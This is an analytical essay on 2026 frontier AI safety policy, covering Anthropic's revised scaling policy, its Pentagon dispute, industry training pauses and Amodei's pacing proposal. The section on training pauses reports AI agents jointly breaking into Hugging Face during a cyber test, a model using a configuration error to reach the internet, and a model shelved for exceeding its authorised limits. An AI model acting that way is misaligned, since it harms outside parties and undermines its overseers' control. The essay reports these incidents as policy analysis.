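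Even if a pausing firm lost all its influence, the world would not necessarily become less safe. In Gan's model, one company slowing down alone still makes catastrophe somewhat less likely. But Gan assumes that all companies are equally careful, while Anthropic's argument depends on its being more careful than others. Anthropic would need to show that its presence at the frontier prevents more harm than it causes by pushing rivals to go faster. The practices that rivals copied are evidence of the benefit, but they are little help in judging how much Anthropic speeds rivals up.

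Other developers can use much of the same reasoning. Any developer can claim that stopping would achieve little while others continue, though xAI and DeepSeek would struggle to claim that a pause would leave the field to less careful companies, since the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave both an F. Any government can likewise claim that stopping would achieve little while another country continues. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A Chinese official who distrusts the United States could make an equivalent argument.

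Anthropic's policy does make it harder for the company to use its rivals as an excuse without explaining itself. If Anthropic thinks the risk from the whole industry is high and goes ahead partly because of what its rivals are doing, it must compare its safeguards with theirs, explain the benefits of continuing and describe its efforts to get regulation. A rival could make the same argument without accepting any of these duties.

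### Was the old promise credible?

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) defends the change. He led the rewrite at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, so he has a personal stake. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he accepts that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause even if others did not, and that the company was responsible for this.

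In the online discussion of Karnofsky's post, one participant recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. Critics also argued that a rule is not a commitment if the company can change it whenever it likes. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what, and that his own earlier writing had proposed escape clauses and treated voluntary policies as a route to regulation. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an early defence of such policies, supports him on the last point, since it already said that voluntary action by companies was not enough.

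Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed Anthropic's honesty in announcing the change before it broke a rule. He still thought the company had broken promises that people had relied on, and that this made it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. In a follow-up post, he called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He cited the analyst Peter Wildeford's view that Anthropic's experiment in self-governance will have largely failed unless the company meets its own recommendations for the industry, at least while it is ahead.

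Some people had never believed the promise. In a comment on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, written before version 3.0, one reader argued that the policy did not strictly require a pause and that Anthropic was unlikely to pause and wait for sufficient safeguards. Williams and Freund also thought a pause unlikely. They add that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

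The promise seems to have worked as a deadline for safeguards that Anthropic could build without a serious competitive loss, since it helped get the ASL-3 protections built. There is much less reason to think it would have made the company accept such a loss, and Anthropic withdrew it before facing that choice.

Williams and Freund were initially rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive. They prefer an honest statement of Anthropic's limits to a promise it would not keep, and they value the new reports. They also warn that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may weaken their own rules without becoming more open. They suggest commitments that would not depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. Both would be a small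 burden compared with a long pause, so competition is a poor reason for leaving them out.

### When every firm watches the others

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also made their safety rules depend on what competitors do. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

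Under these clauses, OpenAI starts with strict requirements and may lower them after a rival's release, which everyone can see. Anthropic starts with weaker requirements for highly capable models and raises them if it is satisfied about its competitors' safety or its own lead, both of which are hard to observe. Google DeepMind's wording is the least specific and gives no clear trigger for raising or lowering requirements.

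Each developer has a reason to remain strict if all the others are strict. But if they are all waiting for proof that the others are careful, they may stay at the lower standard even though they would all prefer the higher one, as can happen in Fudenberg and Koh's model. When clauses start from a low standard, some developer has to adopt the higher one first.

Standards can also fall because companies misjudge their rivals. A company with four careful rivals and a 90% chance of recognising each one as careful will recognise all four only 66% of the time (0.9⁴), if its judgements are independent. In the other 34% of cases, it has a reason to relax its own standards even though every rival is careful. Its rivals may then notice and relax theirs too. If better inspection raised the accuracy to 99%, the company would recognise all four 96% of the time. Embedded evaluators, outside experts with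 access similar to an employee's, could help in this way. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with some.

Inspection cannot solve the problem if a rival really is careless. One careless developer at the frontier, private or state-backed, is enough to cancel Anthropic's promise to match its competitors and to let OpenAI consider lowering its requirements. A national law could make every domestic developer meet the same standard, but a careless foreign developer outside that law could still have both effects.

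## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

In February 2026, the same week it withdrew its promise to pause, Anthropic refused to give up two limits on how the US military could use Claude. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, then excluded Anthropic's products from military work. This time the pressure on a safety practice came from Anthropic's own government, as a customer, rather than from a competitor.

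### The contract and the two limits

At first the government used Claude without objecting to Anthropic's limits. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through the software company Palantir, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. In March 2025 the Pentagon adopted Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its rules were looser than the civilian ones but still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those rules in place, the Pentagon's security agency cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

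The disagreement began that autumn, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can't ban Anthropic's AI models* (2026) reports that the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to lift all of them except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, which can kill without a person making the decision. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

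Anthropic gave technical reasons for both limits. It said a surveillance system built on Claude might collect far more information than its users intended and so break civil liberties laws. For autonomous warfare, it said Claude was not yet reliable enough to make decisions where a mistake could have grave consequences. Amodei also argued publicly that some uses of AI could undermine democratic values. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore mainly about who had the right to decide how Claude could be used.

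On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and stop it working with the Pentagon's partners. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too risky to buy and the second that it is essential to national security. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

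### From the February orders to two opposite rulings

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

Hegseth's order, read literally, threatened Anthropic far more than the loss of its Pentagon work did. It covered Anthropic's suppliers as well as its customers, so a cloud company that sold to the military might have had to stop renting Anthropic the computing power it needs to stay at the frontier. But at a hearing in March, a government lawyer conceded that this part of the order had "absolutely no legal effect at all".

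The formal designation of 3 March rested on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March blocking Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the designation under one of the laws, because she found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. Lin (2026) left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and move to another supplier.

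The appeals court in Washington was less sympathetic, and on 8 April it refused to suspend the designation under the second law while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial control of military AI purchases during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*.

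Lin gave her final judgment on 27 August. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she called the government's record of its reasons "slim". Anthropic won on free speech, fair procedure and the limits of the first law, but lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. The evidence included an email to Amodei from Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the main memo supporting the designation. Michael wrote the day after the Pentagon finalised the designation that the two sides were "very close here" on contract terms, Mondaq reported. Lin thought that nobody who really feared sabotage would have kept negotiating.

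On 25 September the Washington court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Why the courts disagreed

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
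| Does the law require hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Was the procedure fair? | No | Any failures made no difference |
| Designation | Struck down | Upheld |

Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* attributes part of the disagreement to the wording of the laws. The second law covers the risk that anyone might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On this reading, Anthropic's motives for training Claude to refuse certain tasks did not matter. The judges had no reason to doubt its "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic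 A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The majority also had examples of Claude's limits causing trouble. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use (Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026)). But Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026)). The remaining danger was that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the second law required malicious intent too.

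Both courts worked from the same basic facts, so the wording does not explain why they disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. Their findings can both be right only if different measures had different motives. Lin was also judging Trump's and Hegseth's sweeping public orders, which attacked Anthropic's "rhetoric" and "arrogance". The Washington court was judging a narrower exclusion from Pentagon work, which fits better with a dispute over a contract term.

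That narrower exclusion is now in force. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and forbid contractors to use Anthropic's products on Pentagon work. According to Mondaq, contractors must remove Claude only if a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing. They can still use it for other customers, and the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the designation under the first law.

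Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, while the request was pending, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would grant it. The full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

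### Should a supplier limit military use?

The Pentagon's case rests on accountability and reliability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the laws on surveillance and weapons, but neither controls Anthropic's terms of use. Soldiers also need to know in advance that their tools will work. Michael told the San Francisco court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. An officer under attack cannot wait for that call, and a model that refuses a task mid-operation could get people killed. If every supplier set its own limits, the military's options would depend on whose model it was using.

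Anthropic denied wanting any say over operations and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It claimed only the right to decide what it sells. A developer usually knows better than its customers where its model is unreliable. In a brief quoted by MLex, Anthropic wrote that Hegseth "did not uncover a plot to sabotage military systems" but simply disagreed with its refusal to drop two limits. If the Pentagon can blacklist a supplier for stating a limit, other suppliers have a reason to keep quiet about their products' weaknesses, which would make soldiers less safe.

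The scope of Anthropic's limits is disputed. In a television interview on 20 November, Michael said that Anthropic also barred battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The San Francisco court's account of the negotiations mentions only the two exceptions. If Michael is right, Anthropic would be much less useful to a military customer than its own description suggests.

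The Pentagon's argument is a good reason not to buy Claude, and Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon was free to stop. The argument may also justify keeping Claude out of systems that contractors build for the military, but it does not justify stopping the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design a website, which is Lin's example of what Trump's order would do. The hardest question in the case is whether the Pentagon needed to do more than end its own contract. Lin found that the Pentagon had not recorded which milder measures it had considered, but the Washington majority accepted that no milder measure would have worked.

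### What the ruling means for rivals

Rivals moved quickly to offer their models for defence and classified work, Mondaq reported. Outside defence, one of Anthropic's partners, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised the concerns Anthropic had.

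Hegseth's January order sets the starting terms for all these suppliers. Under an "any lawful use" clause, a developer can add limits that repeat existing law, but it cannot forbid a lawful use unless the Pentagon makes an exception. A rival could therefore announce the same two limits as Anthropic while accepting much weaker ones. For example, a contract might ban autonomous weapons only where the law or Pentagon policy already requires human control, and the Pentagon can change its policy.

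A developer could instead train its model to refuse certain tasks, whatever the contract allows. The Washington ruling makes that risky, because the majority treated Claude's built-in restrictions as part of the danger. The other leading developers also train their models to refuse some requests, so the Pentagon could make a similar case against any of them after a refusal. It has little reason to do so while a supplier accepts its terms, which gives each supplier an incentive to keep accepting them.

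Government purchasing can weaken safety limits in this way even when no law forbids them. Normally a firm that turns down a contract loses only that contract. Anthropic also lost the right to supply other companies' Pentagon work, so refusing carried a higher safety tax.

### What the refusal cost

Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $100 million a year. Before the dispute, the company expected annual recurring revenue of "several hundred million dollars" from the public sector in 2026, and billions over the following five years. It now says it has lost billions of dollars in business, according to Al Jazeera and Reuters reports relayed in Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. No court has confirmed that figure. The table compares these amounts with Anthropic's total annualised revenue, which passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026,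 according to a Reuters source. The ranges in the last two rows are assumptions about what "several hundred million" and "billions" mean.

| Possible loss | Amount | Share of $65 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon agreement, per year | up to $100 million | 0.15% |
| Expected public-sector revenue, per year | $300–900 million | 0.5–1.4% |
| Anthropic's own estimate of lost business | $2–5 billion | 3–8% |

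The rows overlap, so adding them would count some losses twice. The last row is also less comparable, because lost deals may run for several years. The percentages would have been higher in February, when Anthropic's total revenue was smaller. The growth Anthropic gave up may matter more than current sales, since its public-sector revenue quadrupled between December 2025 and the end of January.

The court declarations also describe damage outside the public sector. Within days of the February orders, customers had delayed deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and some had cancelled contracts. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic how the orders would affect them. Anthropic was trying to prove harm, so it had a reason to emphasise these losses, and delayed deals may still go ahead. The declarations also predate the injunction, which probably prevented some of the damage.

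Even the high estimate would not threaten Anthropic's solvency or its place at the frontier. A developer that relied more on public-sector customers, as Z.ai does, would find a similar refusal much harder to afford. Anthropic's position at the frontier may also have protected it, because a supplier with a weaker model would have been easier to replace. The Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after talks had collapsed, according to CNBC reporting relayed by Freedom Bunker. The government also discussed using Anthropic's newer Mythos model for cyber defence.

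The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will accept a loss to keep a safety practice. When it refused, it knew about Hegseth's threat and could not know that a court would block the broadest measures. It had given up its promise to pause in the same week, but a long pause could have made it lose its place at the frontier. The two decisions suggest that Anthropic will accept substantial losses to keep its limits, though perhaps not the loss of its place at the frontier.

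Anthropic may also have won customers or staff through the dispute. The court record is unlikely to show such gains, because the company had no reason to list new business while it was trying to prove harm. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacity. Anthropic competes to hire such people, but signing a brief does not show that they would change employers. Anthropic could help show whether the dispute attracted staff by publishing how many recruits cite the refusal as a reason for joining.

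## The training pauses and the call for a slowdown in 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training or testing because of safety problems. The pauses lasted days or weeks, and both companies remained at the frontier. A leading firm can therefore probably pause briefly without falling behind. These pauses are much weaker evidence about whether a firm could keep its position through a long pause, or through one during which its closest rival continued.

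### What the companies stopped

In July, while OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws, many of the agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, an outside platform where developers share AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic. In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

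Much of the work the companies stopped was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives.

| Company | What it stopped | How long | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | The July attack |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The July attack |
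| Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks, announced on 31 August | Incidents in its own cyber evaluations |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | The September incident |
| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved, as reported on 28 September | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits |

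The August entries come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Reuters reported the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, citing the Wall Street Journal. The 11-day figure is OpenAI's own, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI used the September pause to test its defences. It had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments, repaired the weaknesses they found, and resumed training with internet access blocked. Some of the lost training time went to security work that the company would have needed anyway.

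The pauses covered different activities, so adding up their lengths would exaggerate the delay. OpenAI still launched its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September despite the August pause. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a larger commercial step, but a model that exceeds its authority is also a poor product, because customers who let an agent into their computer systems need to know that it will do only what it is authorized to do.

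### What the pauses cost

There is no clear sign that either company lost its place. Their models held the top two places in the July rankings, and in mid-September Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* still described the two companies as dominating progress at the frontier. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) described Anthropic as winning the race while it prepared its stock-market listing. Both writers were judging only the effects of the summer pauses, because OpenAI's 11-day pause had not yet begun.

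Gan's model of three equal companies would predict such a small effect. With Gan's numbers, finishing 11 days after its rivals would lower a company's chance of winning the prize from 33.3% to about 32.7%, a change too small to detect in real sales or rankings.

A developer that pauses training can keep selling its existing products. Any loss of revenue or users would come later, when its next model is late and customers have had time to try a competitor's. Ten Chinese companies launched 16 models in September, according to a Nikkei count reported by NDTV. The main American developers launched or updated at least 10 to 12 in the same month. Rivals clearly kept working, but these counts mix major models with minor variants, and developers must have trained many of the models before the pause.

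A company that pauses training could gain or lose support among its staff. In July more than 1,300 employees of American frontier developers signed a letter about pacing, which means deliberately slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools for it, according to Fist and Khan in *Should we pace AI self-improvement*. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Employees who hold these views may be more willing to stay at a company that pauses. But because they asked for an international effort, some might object if their own employer slowed down alone.

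Other causes are hard to rule out because, in the same months, OpenAI launched one major model, shelved another and dealt with the aftermath of the attack. Any of these could have changed its revenue or reputation. The usual solution is to compare OpenAI with a similar company that did not pause, but Anthropic, the closest match, had also stopped some work.

The pauses also don't show that either company would accept a large loss to protect the public. After its agents attacked another company, OpenAI had legal and commercial reasons to stop them from doing it again. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, was investigating several AI developers, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

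In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He has an interest in people believing this, and outsiders could check it more easily if Anthropic published estimates of the revenue it gave up. Anthropic's decision that month to pause the general release of new advanced models could be a better test than the summer pauses. If OpenAI kept releasing models for several months while Anthropic held back, any movement of customers between them would help show how the pause affected Anthropic's business.

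### Amodei's case for pacing

Amodei's September essay built on these short pauses to argue for a longer slowdown. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The other was the July attack, which convinced him that agents could cause far more damage once they became more capable. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gave no probability for this personal forecast.

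Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because models were too weak to show the behaviour that worries researchers. Current models do show it, so safety researchers could make good use of the time. Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

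He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The second needs government help, partly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. For the third, Amodei listed several possible agreements, which *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) summarises. The easiest would ban certain dangerous uses of AI. Harder ones would require tests for severe risks, create a global standards body or limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. He thought a broad limit on AI progress would be hardest of all, because a country that secretly broke it could gain so much.

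Amodei argued that unless China agrees to slow down too, democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. If they slowed down more, Chinese projects would overtake them. He therefore wants to widen the lead by restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, preventing smuggling and protecting models from theft.

Amodei expected the export restrictions and the plan's other measures to widen democracies' lead over the next three to five years, but he feared a catastrophic attack within 6 to 12 months. Democracies would have to get through most of that shorter period with roughly the lead they already had.

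### How much of the lead a pause uses

The cost of a pause depends on whether rivals slow down too. Let d be the share of a rival's progress that stops when the leader stops. Then

lead used = length of pause × (1 − d)

Mozilla estimated in September that leading closed American models were just over four months ahead of open-weight ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. A two-week halt would cut a four-month lead by about an eighth if rivals lose no time (d = 0). If half of the rivals' progress depends on the leader's results (d = 0.5), the lead would shrink by only a quarter of a month, or a sixteenth. With d = 0, the same halt would cut a two-month lead, the approximate lead over Kimi K3 in July, by a quarter, but would cut the eight-month lead that CAISI estimated over DeepSeek V4 Pro by only a sixteenth.

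Dividing the lead by (1 − d) gives the longest total delay before rivals draw level:

| Share of rivals' progress that depends on the leader (d) | Longest delay with a four-month lead |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 months |
| 0.5 | 8 months |
| 0.67 | 12 months |
| 0.83 | 24 months |

Gaining the year or two that Amodei wants without Chinese agreement or a wider lead would require about two-thirds to five-sixths of Chinese progress to depend on American results.

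Chinese developers probably depend on American models to some extent if the distillation accusations against them are right. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to draw on. The essay *America First* finds it plausible that pacing American developers would also slow open models elsewhere, but calls this speculation.

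A short pause probably shrinks the lead more than these arguments suggest. When the leader stops training for two weeks, rivals can still learn from everything it has already released. The pause would slow them only once they ran out of material to copy, perhaps months later. The dependence d is therefore likely to be close to zero for a two-week halt and larger for a long one, so an eighth is the more realistic figure for the two-week halt.

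A developer could also keep training but hold back its new models. Elon Musk, who runs xAI's parent company SpaceX, supported Amodei's proposal but thought this more likely than a slowdown in research, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back releases would deprive rivals of models to copy while preserving the developer's lead. But it would not have prevented the July attack, which took place during an internal test.

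### Would any lead feel large enough?

Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, doubts that the United States would slow down even with a much larger lead. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead the country needed to be, nobody had a clear answer. Several wanted stricter chip controls first so that they would feel comfortable limiting the pace of development later. She concluded from American policy that the implicit answer was always "the larger, the better".

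Qian argues that fear of China rests partly on advantages that matter little at the frontier and would not let it catch up quickly during a slowdown. China has many talented researchers, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. It has plenty of electricity but lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into enough computing. Chinese and American developers also train largely on the same internet data.

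Qian probably underestimates the reasons for concern about the frontier itself. Kimi K3's third place in July came from a direct comparison of models, and a policymaker could reasonably think a two-month lead too small to risk. Her argument is stronger as a prediction about what would happen if the lead grew. American officials could test it by saying now how large a lead would justify a slowdown. If the lead reached that size and officials then raised the threshold, her prediction would have been right.

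In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei never shows how a small lead in AI models would become military dominance, which also depends on manufacturing, energy and alliances. If Bauschard is right, losing a month or two of the lead would be less dangerous than Amodei suggests, and democracies could accept a longer pause.

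President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The pessimistic race models make the same assumption. If Trump believes it, a larger lead might not persuade him to slow down.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported in September. He pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. On this view, each company can decide for itself when a model needs more time. This approach works for faults that would also hurt the company, but it does not help a careful developer whose rivals release their models without waiting.

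The Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", in a passage that Alberto quotes. The newspaper's opinion is not Beijing's negotiating position, but Amodei's plan does give Beijing grounds for suspicion because it would tighten controls on Chinese access to chips while asking China to cooperate on safety. Chinese leaders have little reason to accept a limit on the speed of AI development if they expect it to preserve an American lead, though they might accept a ban on uses that threaten both countries.

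### Do safety rules protect the leading companies?

Many critics distrust the call for a slowdown because it came from one of the leading AI companies. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry set its own pace. Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the timing was "very suspicious", since cheap Chinese open-weight models were undercutting American developers, though she still thinks the companies' safety concerns are real. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warned against allowing the companies to form a "safety cartel".

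The objection is strongest for rules with a fixed cost. If every developer had to spend a hypothetical $20 million a year on audits, that would be 0.03% of Anthropic's annualised revenue of $65 billion in July, 2% of DeepSeek's $1 billion in September, and 40% of a start-up's $50 million. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that such burdens would crush new companies while established ones could easily pay. Governments could avoid much of this harm by applying the rules only to developers whose models exceed a certain level of capability.

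A limit on how fast every developer can improve its models preserves the leader's position, because followers cannot catch up. If the limit is on how capable a model can be, the leader must wait there while followers close the gap. The same company might therefore support one limit and oppose the other.

Limiting the speed of American AI development would also be a strange way to protect American companies from Chinese competitors, because it would slow only the American companies. Protecting them from cheap foreign models would require chip controls, bans on using those models, or restrictions on open weights. These measures deserve more suspicion than pacing, and Amodei's proposal combines pacing with tighter chip controls. But because users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, restricting such models can serve safety as well as the leading companies' profits.

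FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned that companies might use safety concerns to obtain rules that keep competitors out, according to Baker Botts. His agency's investigation relies instead on existing consumer protection law, which lets the government punish harmful conduct without first deciding who may develop AI.

### The accord, the evaluators and the talks with China

The American government's main response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of checks. Each company would monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and let an independent board committee review the results.

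Two months later most of this remained a plan. On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported:

- **By 31 December 2026:** form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how the monitoring will work.
- **By 31 January 2027:** adopt minimum internal standards. The companies will also "aim to" have the board committee meet by then.

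The accord is voluntary and has no enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The accord does not apply to state-backed developers in China or the Gulf. Because it does not limit the speed of development, it puts the signatories at little disadvantage against those rivals, but it also does not provide the time that Amodei wants.

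Evaluators have made more progress at Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models.

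Anthropic can require METR to remove narrowly defined details from its reports but cannot veto its findings. METR can publicly challenge a removal without revealing the removed details. But the biosecurity group SecureBio, which is reviewing only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, needs approval to publish.

These rights matter because Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies also choose their evaluators, which gives an evaluator that wants more work a reason to be lenient. The arrangement would be more convincing if a government or an independent body chose the evaluators.

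OpenAI has promised to admit evaluators on similar terms. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. Outside reviewers can evidently find problems a company has missed. They could also confirm to rivals that a company had paused.

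Neither company's arrangement covers a state-backed developer. A Chinese company would have strong commercial and political reasons to keep an American organisation out of its offices, so verification there would probably need Chinese evaluators whom both governments trusted. In his November essay, Amodei asks for laws requiring embedded evaluators, audits and speed limits, but American laws could not impose these on foreign developers.

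A safety agreement between the United States and China could bind private Chinese developers as well as those with state shareholders, because Beijing has shown with Manus that it can overrule a company's plans. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios. Amodei welcomed the channel in his November essay. But reporting an incident does not oblige either country to slow down, and a government may prefer to hide an embarrassing failure.

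## Anthropic's finances and stock-market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its prospectus gives a much clearer view of a safety-focused firm's finances than earlier estimates and leaks. Anthropic is solvent and has far more cash than it needs for the next year. It must eventually earn or raise enough to pay suppliers about $900 billion, nearly all of it for computing power, which is far more than safety research costs.

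### Revenue, cash and an accounting loss

Anthropic amended the prospectus on 2 November to add its third-quarter results, which Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) compared with the second quarter's:

| | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.56 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Net result | $66.3 billion loss | $23.29 billion loss |

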